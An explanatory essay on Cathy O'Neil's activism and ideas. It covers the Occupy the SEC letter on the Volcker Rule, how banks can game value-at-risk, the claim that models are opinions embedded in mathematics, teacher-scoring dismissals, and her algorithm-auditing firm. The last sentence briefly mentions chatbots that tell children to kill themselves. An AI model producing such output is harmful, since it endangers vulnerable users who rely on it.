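The group's members differed over how much of the old system was worth saving. Some were nostalgic for the days when investment banks were partnerships and the Glass-Steagall Act kept them separate from ordinary banks. Others had lost more of their faith in the system. Appel describes "Andrew", a securities lawyer and former Republican who had been a senior manager at a bond insurer. He had found that 10% to 20% of the loans in any mortgage pool would probably default, whatever the rating, and his board had pressed him to insure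 more of the bonds anyway. "Patrick", who had worked in accounting and market risk, still believed that derivatives had done some good by making loans available to families like his own. During the crisis, accountants at his bank had asked him how to reclassify investments to avoid reporting losses. Members also disagreed about tactics. A private-equity executive complained that scruffy young people had become the face of the movement and wanted shopkeepers and industrialists to represent it instead.

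Andrew's story bears on whether people in the mortgage business believed the ratings, but his default estimate doesn't settle the question. If 20% of borrowers default and lenders recover half the money, the pool loses 10%, which would wipe out the middle tranche in the earlier example but leave the top one untouched. His account of September 2007 is more damaging, because he says his chief executive refused to tell investors about a $500 million loss. But Appel chose these two men because their careers had been so close to the center of the crisis, so their stories aren't typical, and she changed their names, which makes the stories hard to check.

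### Rewriting the Volcker Rule

The group's most ambitious project concerned the Volcker Rule, the part of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act that limits banks' trading on their own account. Banks may still trade to serve customers or to hedge, but these trades are hard to tell from forbidden ones. For example, a bank might buy $50 million of bonds from a pension fund that wants to sell. The bank has served a customer if it resells the bonds as soon as it finds a buyer, but it has placed a bet if it keeps them because its trader expects the price to rise. The two trades look identical on the first day. In October 2011, regulators proposed to look for forbidden trading partly in banks' risk numbers, since wild swings in them might be a sign of betting.

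O'Neil knew from working at RiskMetrics how easily a bank could lower its VaR by changing the method. In her mathbabe post *Occupy the SEC* (2011), she complained that the proposal required a daily 99% VaR without specifying how to calculate it, how much past data to use or which risks to include. She wanted banks to report several versions side by side. In January 2012, she told eleven SEC staff on a conference call that if she were a bank, she could make her risk numbers as small as she wanted. They were friendly and said they would love her to suggest better wording. O'Neil concluded that the SEC needed to hire people who had gamed such rules themselves.

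By then, a group called Occupy the SEC, which O'Neil described as a subgroup of Alt Banking, was going through the proposal line by line. The comment letter from Occupy the SEC (2012) ran to 325 pages and answered 244 of the regulators' 395 questions. It was the longest submitted, according to The Nation's *Occupying the SEC for a Stronger Volcker Rule*, although the securities industry's main association filed five separate letters. The finance writer Salmon (2012) called Occupy the SEC's letter "absolutely astonishing", and even the free-market Reason Foundation praised its research in *Occupy the SEC*.

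O'Neil is not among the seven members named in the letter. In *Occupy the SEC shows us all how to occupy* (mathbabe, 2013), she said she had talked to them "briefly" about risk models. Still, the letter includes several of her suggestions. It asked for VaR at both the 95% and 99% levels, calculated from one year and from five years of data, and suggested further versions with decay factors of 0.97 and 0.99. It also asked for a daily assessment of the risk that trading partners would fail, which O'Neil had criticized the proposal for leaving out.

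The most useful suggestion was a benchmark portfolio. Regulators would publish a list of investments, and every bank would calculate the VaR of that list. If the regulators' model gave $20 million and a bank's gave $12 million, the difference could only come from the models. The letter credited the idea to Vikram Pandit, Citigroup's chief executive, who had proposed it in the *Financial Times* in January 2012. O'Neil had recommended "something benchmarked" two months before Pandit. A bank might still do well on the list while hiding risk in other investments, so the letter said a series of benchmarks for different types of investment would be better.

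Another proposal concerned the regulators' plan to make banks report skewness and kurtosis, which measure how lopsided profits and losses are and how prone they are to extremes. The letter, like O'Neil, argued that this required two years of daily data. To show that 30 or 90 days was too little, it suggested drawing repeated samples from Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard model of fat tails. But that distribution has infinite kurtosis and undefined skewness, so two years of data wouldn't produce stable estimates either.

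The letter warned that risk numbers would miss the vast majority of forbidden trading and that regulators should never treat them as decisive. But it also said that any significant VaR on a trading desk should count as an early warning, because honest dealers carried almost no market risk. That standard is too strict, since a bank that buys $50 million of bonds from a pension fund carries a real risk until it finds a buyer.

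### What the letter achieved

Regulators approved the final rule on December 10, 2013, more than two years after Congress's deadline. Occupy the SEC had tried to sue them over the delay, but a judge found that the group had no standing. O'Neil reported that the rule, "or at least its preamble", referred to the letter 284 times. She thought the rule would probably have been much worse without the group's work.

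The number of citations is a poor measure of the letter's influence, because regulators have to respond to significant comments and a letter that answers 244 questions contains many points to address. Akshat Tewary, who co-wrote it, said in a newspaper interview quoted by Happening Here (2013) that the regulators had agreed with the group in many places and disagreed in many others.

The rule's text changed enough that Piwowar (2013), then an SEC commissioner, objected in *Dissenting Statement Regarding Adoption of Rule Implementing the Volcker Rule* that it was "substantially different" from the proposal. Regulators cut the list of required measures from 17 to seven. They dropped skewness and kurtosis, which the letter had described as useless as defined, and kept banks' sensitivities to individual risks, which it had described as the most useful measure. They also applied the measures to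 individual trading desks, as the letter had recommended. But banks had their own reasons to want a shorter list. The regulators adopted neither the benchmark portfolio nor the detailed instructions for VaR. Banks could still use any generally accepted method that fitted their existing capital rules, so O'Neil's main objection remained largely unaddressed.

Occupy the SEC's *Volcker Rule Report Card* (2013) gave the final rule a C-. The group liked the requirement that chief executives certify compliance but disliked the exemption for repurchase agreements, a form of short-term borrowing against securities. It also feared that banks could still disguise bets as hedges of their combined positions.

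JPMorgan's "whale" losses may have mattered more than any letter. An article quoted by Americans for Financial Reform (2014), a coalition that campaigned for tougher rules, argued that the bank had led the fight against reform until its losses ruined the case. O'Neil had made a similar point in May 2012, when she wrote that JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had been on the verge of fatally weakening the rule. The losses probably helped save the rule, while the letter is more likely to have influenced its details.

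When regulators proposed to revise the rule five years later, Occupy the SEC (2018) was still writing to them. Congress exempted most small banks that year. Regulators reduced the reporting requirements in 2019 and relaxed the limits on investing in funds in 2020, but the basic ban remained in place.

### Credit unions, open letters and a book

Alt Banking also wanted to help people leave the big banks. Credit unions belong to their depositors and often charge less than banks, but each accepts only certain people, such as the residents of one neighborhood or the employees of one company. At the end of April 2012, members of the group were building an app that would list the credit unions a user could join.

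A credit union trade association announced in November 2011 that at least 650,000 customers had moved $4.5 billion out of banks in five weeks. A friend of O'Neil's who wrote on her blog as FogOfWar estimated that this was only about 0.05% of US bank deposits, though he thought it impressive for such a short time. He admitted that some of these customers were probably reacting to Bank of America's new $5 debit card fee.

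After JPMorgan disclosed its losses in May 2012, the group published an open letter to Dimon titled "Recovery begins when addiction ends". Friedrich announced in *Who will Regulate the Superheroes on Wall Street?* that Occupy the SEC would march to demand an investigation of Dimon. The SEC fined the bank $200 million the following year but did not charge him. In September 2013, Alt Banking published *Occupy Finance*, a book that explained the financial system to general readers and proposed reforms.

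All this arguably changed little. The biggest banks stayed big, and Appel found that Ross's half of the original group, by then called Occupy Bank, was still only exploring the idea of a bank in 2014. Alt Banking was still meeting that September, though with different people. Appel saw signs of a wider shift, because ideas she had heard at Occupy were appearing in official papers. The Federal Reserve had discussed reducing what struggling homeowners owed, and the Postal Service's inspector general had proposed basic banking at post offices. She shows that the ideas were similar, but not that anyone had taken them from Occupy.

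O'Neil never expected a revolution, and wrote in November 2011 that the best-case scenario was probably that "we will influence the conversation". The Volcker letter did that, at least among regulators. The movement also gave her a place to try out her ideas. On May 1, 2012, she gave a talk called "Weapons of Math Destruction" at an open-air "Free University" in Madison Square Park.

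## The claim that models are opinions embedded in mathematics

O'Neil began making the argument behind that title eight months before the talk, before Occupy Wall Street began. In mathbabe's *What is the mission statement of the mathematician?* (2011), she told other mathematicians that they misjudged how the public sees models. Mathematicians know that every argument starts from assumptions and expect everyone else to know it too. But most people, she wrote, think of models as "nearly magical boxes". They don't ask what a model assumes, how large its errors are, or how many other models with similar assumptions could have given very different results.

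O'Neil offered two explanations for why people trust mathematical models. The innocent one is that nobody can be an expert in everything, so people trust mortgage models much as they trust airplanes. The other is what she called "a kind of scam", in which people "flash the mathematics badge" to win trust for models that haven't earned it, much as police officers can abuse the authority of a badge. She wanted mathematicians to object, and to explain where the mathematics in a model ends and politics, greed or ignorance begins.

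One reader asked O'Neil to name some of the culprits. Another pointed out that the mathematician John Ewing had attacked "mathematical intimidation" in the *Notices* that May. Ewing was writing about the scoring of schoolteachers, which later became her main example.

### From markets to people

O'Neil first thought of data science as an escape from finance. In SuperDataScience's 2026 interview *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On*, she recalled her relief at no longer "doing bad stuff". She was working in online advertising, where models predict what people will click on and buy. Meanwhile, her colleagues at Occupy were teaching her to ask who has power and who usually suffers from bias, and she began to ask this about her own work. She came to see data science, in Amstat News's (2023) summary, as a way to make lucky people luckier and unlucky people unluckier. When she warned other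 data scientists that she had seen this before, they told her to "shush", just as people in finance had.

In her *Data Skeptic post* (2013) on mathbabe, O'Neil called the new work much the same, "in tenor if not in the details", as what quants had done for decades. Financial models could manipulate markets, but she found the new models scarier because they could manipulate people.

The post advertised O'Neil's short e-book *On Being a Data Skeptic* (O'Reilly, 2013). Part of it updates a 2006 essay by Susan Webber, who blogs as Yves Smith, on management's addiction to numbers. The e-book is milder than O'Neil's later work. She praised spam filters, criticized people who dismiss data science as hype and gave practical advice to "nerds" and "business people" in turn. But it already contains most of her argument. Modelers can rarely measure what they care about, so they use proxies, and the model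 takes no account of whatever they leave out. They also choose how to measure success. If one card payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a model that labels every payment honest is right 99.9% of the time but catches no fraud. Mathematics has what she called a "sanitizing effect", because it makes a conclusion that rests on these choices look inevitable.

### Dinner and baseball

In *Weapons of Math Destruction*, O'Neil defined a model as an abstract representation of some process, whether it runs on a computer or in someone's head. Her example was cooking for her family. The inputs are the food in the house, what each child likes, and her time and energy, and the output is a meal. She judges the meal by how satisfied everyone seems, how much they ate and how healthy the food was, and uses the result to plan the next one. If she wrote the model down for someone else to use, she would add constraints,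 such as a ration of Pop-Tarts just large enough "to forestall an open rebellion".

The ration is her opinion, and her children would set a different one. To see how such an opinion gets into the mathematics, suppose the model scores each meal out of 10 for enjoyment and for health, and gives health a weight *w*:

score = (1 − *w*) × enjoyment + *w* × health

Pop-Tarts get 9 for enjoyment and 1 for health, and chicken with asparagus gets 6 and 8. If health has weight *w* and enjoyment has weight 1 − *w*, the Pop-Tarts score 9 − 8*w* and the chicken 6 + 2*w*, so the chicken wins if *w* is above 0.3. Pop-Tarts win by 8.2 to 6.2 if a child sets *w* at 0.1, and chicken wins by 7 to 5 if a parent sets it at 0.5. Years of records of what the family ate would improve the estimates of enjoyment but could not show which value of *w* is right.

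O'Neil concluded that "models are opinions embedded in mathematics," a line the Los Angeles Times (2016) quoted in an interview with her. She soon adapted it to software, as in the title of a Mike Norman Economics blog post, *Cathy O’Neil — “Algorithms Are Opinions Embedded in Code”* (2017).

Baseball models contain opinions too, since one team may value home runs more highly than another. O'Neil nevertheless considered them healthy, partly because anyone can look up the statistics. The data consist of hits, balls and strikes, which bear directly on the result, whereas a lender might use a zip code to guess whether someone will repay a loan. Analysts can also see where they went wrong, because a dozen or so games are played each day from April to October.

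Baseball models also benefit from everyone agreeing on what a team is trying to do. Open records and constant checking would improve the dinner model as well, but they wouldn't settle the disagreement over what the family should eat, because the children would still want more Pop-Tarts.

O'Neil called a model a weapon of math destruction if it combined opacity, scale and damage. Her dinner model is harmless partly because it affects only one family. A secret version that planned every school lunch in the country would have both opacity and scale, and could do damage.

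### Who pays for a mistake

The book's first big example is the scoring of teachers in Washington, D.C., which O'Neil retold in The Saturday Evening Post's *The Math Whizzes Who Nearly Brought Down Wall Street* (2017). The school district hired a consultancy, Mathematica, to estimate how much teachers contributed to their students' progress on tests. Mathematica tried to adjust for influences such as poverty and learning disabilities. In 2011 the district dismissed 206 teachers with low evaluations, including Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher whose principal and students' parents had praised her. The test-based score made up half of her evaluation and outweighed the praise.

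Wysocki suspected that someone at her students' previous schools had corrected their answers the year before. Suppose a student who deserved 60 points got 75 because of cheating, and then honestly earned 68 in Wysocki's class. The student would have gained 8 points, but the data would show a loss of 7. Investigators had found an unusually high number of erasures on the tests at one of those schools. A district official called this suggestive but not conclusive, and the dismissal stood.

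Even without cheating, a score that depends on 25 or 30 students is unreliable. In her e-book, O'Neil cited teachers who had received two scores for the same subject in the same year, from different classes, with a correlation of only 24%. If both scores follow a bell curve and a district dismisses the lowest 5% on one, only about 12% of those teachers would also be in the lowest 5% on the other. Washington's scores may have been more consistent, and the district combined them with other evidence. O'Neil has since called the teacher model "a random number generator pretty much". This exaggerates, because the overlap would be 5% if the scores were random, but 12% is still a poor basis for dismissing teachers.

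O'Neil's forecasts at D.E. Shaw were tested against the market every week, and a bad one lost the firm money. When a district wrongly dismisses a good teacher, the teacher loses a job and the district may never find out about the mistake. O'Neil argued that the dismissals even seem to confirm the model, because the district has got rid of 206 "bad" teachers. She overstates this a little, because a district could check how students do under the replacements, though probably only with the same kind of tests. Wysocki, one of the dismissed teachers, found a job within days at a school in a richer district. O'Neil took this to mean that a poor school had lost a good teacher, which is plausible but not proven.

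The contrast with finance is only partial. O'Neil's futures models, like baseball models, had relevant data and quick results. The mortgage ratings were more like the teacher scores, because other people took most of the losses. Her pension-fund project could have been profitable by every measure and still cost savers money.

O'Neil had gone to a hedge fund partly because money was a measure of success she could understand. By the time of the book, she was warning that profit had become a "proxy for truth". Both views can be right, because profit is a reasonable test of a price forecast but a limited test of a payday lender's model. The lender's profit shows only that the model finds borrowers who pay, and it would be just as high if the loans ruined them.

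### Opinions and lies

O'Neil mixes three claims when she uses the slogan: that every model contains choices, that mathematical authority hides those choices, and that some modelers knowingly mislead people.

There is little doubt that models contain choices, and some are unavoidably moral. O'Neil gave a good example in Cato Unbound's *Why We Need Accountable Algorithms* (2017), her opening essay in an online debate run by the libertarian Cato Institute. A group in California wanted an algorithm to decide which reports of child abuse deserved a visit from a caseworker. Investigating an innocent family can do serious harm, and so can ignoring a child in danger. Suppose that ignoring a real case is *k* times as bad as investigating a false one. If the probability of abuse is *p*, the expected harm is 1 − *p* from investigating and *kp* from doing nothing. The group should therefore investigate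 when

*p* > 1 / (1 + *k*)

If *k* is 4, that means any call with a probability above 20%. If *k* is 19, the threshold falls to 5%. Better data can improve the estimate of *p*, but someone has to choose *k*. O'Neil thought data scientists shouldn't make that choice, because their job is to translate society's ethical decisions into code.

O'Neil went on to claim that no algorithm is morally neutral. Caleb Watney of the R Street Institute, a think tank, replied by asking whether a program that plays checkers contains a moral dilemma. He compared algorithms to hammers, which raise ethical questions only when someone uses them. O'Neil had defined an algorithm as a system trained on historical data and optimized for a definition of success. A checkers program can fit that definition, and winning at checkers is not a moral goal, so Watney was right about her wording. But his point barely weakens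 her argument about the child-abuse algorithm, because nobody can build that algorithm without choosing *k*.

Mathematics hides the choices in a model from some people more than others. O'Neil reported that administrators had told thousands of teachers "it's math, you wouldn't understand it". In finance, people who worked closely with the models were harder to fool. The quants who used the Gaussian copula knew its faults, and the bank employee who argued with O'Neil about risk models already made some of the adjustments she wanted. Investors who relied on AAA ratings were further from the models and more trusting. O'Neil also wrote in her e-book that the rating agencies kept their models from the public but described them to the banks whose bonds they rated, and the banks gamed them.

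The charge of deliberate deception comes mainly from her years in finance. In the book's second chapter, she recalls learning that people had "deliberately wielded formulas to impress rather than clarify", a line quoted in Whiki's *O'Neil 2016*, a set of reading notes. Her chief example is the mortgage ratings, which she has explained in two ways. In 2013 she emphasized that modelers had used a bad proxy, the default record of safer mortgages, because the new, riskier kinds had no record of defaults yet. She already thought the choice was politically motivated. By 2016 she was saying that the statisticians didn't believe their own ratings.

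If the rating agencies didn't believe their ratings, the slogan is the wrong description, because a rating that its author doesn't believe is a lie, not an opinion. People who know the value of *w* or *k* can argue for another one, but this remedy may not work against a dishonest modeler, who can publish false reasons along with a false result. Calling a model an opinion can also excuse it, as when the rating agencies argued in court that their ratings were only opinions, protected as free speech.

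### Compared with what?

If every model is an opinion, the slogan can't be used to tell good models from bad ones. Stephen Kissler, a mathematical biologist who reviewed the book in Plus' *Weapons of math destruction*, didn't think O'Neil meant it for that purpose. He took her to mean that subjectivity is "ultimately a good thing" and that the worst damage comes from forgetting or hiding it. He added that these ideas weren't new, though she presented them very clearly. In Data Skeptic's *Review of Weapons of Math Destruction by Cathy O'Neil*, the podcaster agreed with many of her points but thought the book might sometimes stray into alarmism.

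O'Neil therefore has to use her three criteria to separate good models from bad ones, and these criteria also have problems. Opacity is sometimes useful because, as she had warned in the e-book, people will game a transparent model if it relies on proxies and matters enough to them. Damage is hard to judge without asking what would happen if nobody used the model.

That was the main objection in the Cato debate, whose essays appear together in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. Watney argued that human judges are swayed by defendants' looks and by football results. He also pointed to New Jersey, where the jail population fell by 20% in the six months after the state replaced its bail system with one that used risk-assessment software. That drop doesn't show that the software assessed defendants better than a person would have. Watney's stronger point was that the reform probably wouldn't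 have happened without the software.

Julian Sanchez of the Cato Institute argued that bias is easier to find and correct in an algorithm than in thousands of separate human decisions. One of O'Neil's own examples supports him. St. George's Hospital in London automated its medical school admissions and found that the results were sexist and xenophobic. The program had learned this bias from admissions decisions the school made before it automated the process.

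Sanchez also expected competition to correct many errors, since a bank that turns away good borrowers loses money. But the bank can't easily detect that loss. Suppose it rejects 1,000 applicants, of whom 900 would have repaid. It won't learn this unless it lends to some rejected applicants as an experiment, or a competitor lends to them. O'Neil made the same point about employers who screen applicants by their credit scores. People with low scores can't get jobs, fall further behind on their bills and end up with even lower scores. Sanchez accepted that such feedback loops were the hardest cases, but he doubted that a regulator would spot them in advance. He preferred to have companies let outside researchers examine their models. O'Neil wanted laws, because fairness usually reduces profit and no company wants to pay for it alone.

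The journalist Laura Hudson sided with O'Neil. She pointed out that a person can decide to take a chance on someone, and said that algorithms should be proven fairer before anyone relies on them.

O'Neil had never claimed that human judgment was good. She told The Harvard Gazette in 2016 that she hoped algorithms could one day make prison sentences less racist. She gave her best answer to the objection ten years later, when a Deutsche Bank executive asked her, through the SuperDataScience podcast, whether people hold AI to a higher standard than humans. O'Neil called the question fair and said she favored testing both. She said an organization should compare an algorithm with the people it would replace by running the two side by side first, which would force the organization to decide what good work looks like. School officials had skipped this comparison, she said, partly because they couldn't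 agree on how best to evaluate a teacher.

Her proposal addresses the objection by letting people check, case by case, who is right, but it is harder to carry out than it sounds. A district that can't agree on what makes a good teacher, for example, has no neutral standard for comparing the principal's judgment with the model's output.

### Auditing algorithms

O'Neil tried to turn her criticism into a business. In October 2016 she founded ORCAA (O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing), expecting that employers would pay to find out whether their hiring software broke anti-discrimination laws, but few did. By her account, executives at the health company Optum told her they weren't going to worry about racial bias, some time before a newspaper ran a front-page story about bias in the company's algorithms.

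She already had some evidence that audits could work. While writing the book, she had analyzed a payday lender's records for the attorney general of Illinois. She recalled that the legal limit on interest was about 36% a year, but the company also made customers buy insurance they never used, which raised the effective rate above 500%. The company settled, and O'Neil helped work out how much it owed its customers. It bothered her that her measure of the harm disappeared when the case ended. She thought every lender should have to publish such a figure each quarter.

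O'Neil's method of auditing owes a lot to her time at RiskMetrics, where she saw how easily traders could game value at risk. She therefore gives her clients what she calls a cockpit, a panel of many measures that tracks everything she can think of that might go wrong. A company can make one number look good fairly easily, but doing so with twenty at once is harder.

ORCAA also shares a problem with the rating agencies, because companies often pay for audits of their own systems. O'Neil said that some of her competitors would write "whatever you want to hear for a fee", and she wants the law to make auditors publish their methods, including their code, even if the results stay private. That would let outsiders criticize a weak audit, but the client would still choose and pay the auditor. Her newer nonprofit, OCEAN, avoids this by offering data analysis to lawyers for people who say that technology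 companies have harmed them, though it needs donations.

In the same interview, O'Neil applied her old argument to AI. She described "AI", like "big data" before it, as a marketing term for whatever people are "supposed to be intimidated by and trust somehow". She said algorithms are terrifying when they are secret, people can't avoid them, and no one is responsible for their mistakes, not because they are complex. For example, the scores that some judges use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again can come from adding up points on a simple questionnaire. Chatbots fit this description less well, because most people choose to use them, but she ranked those that tell children to kill themselves among the most terrifying algorithms.
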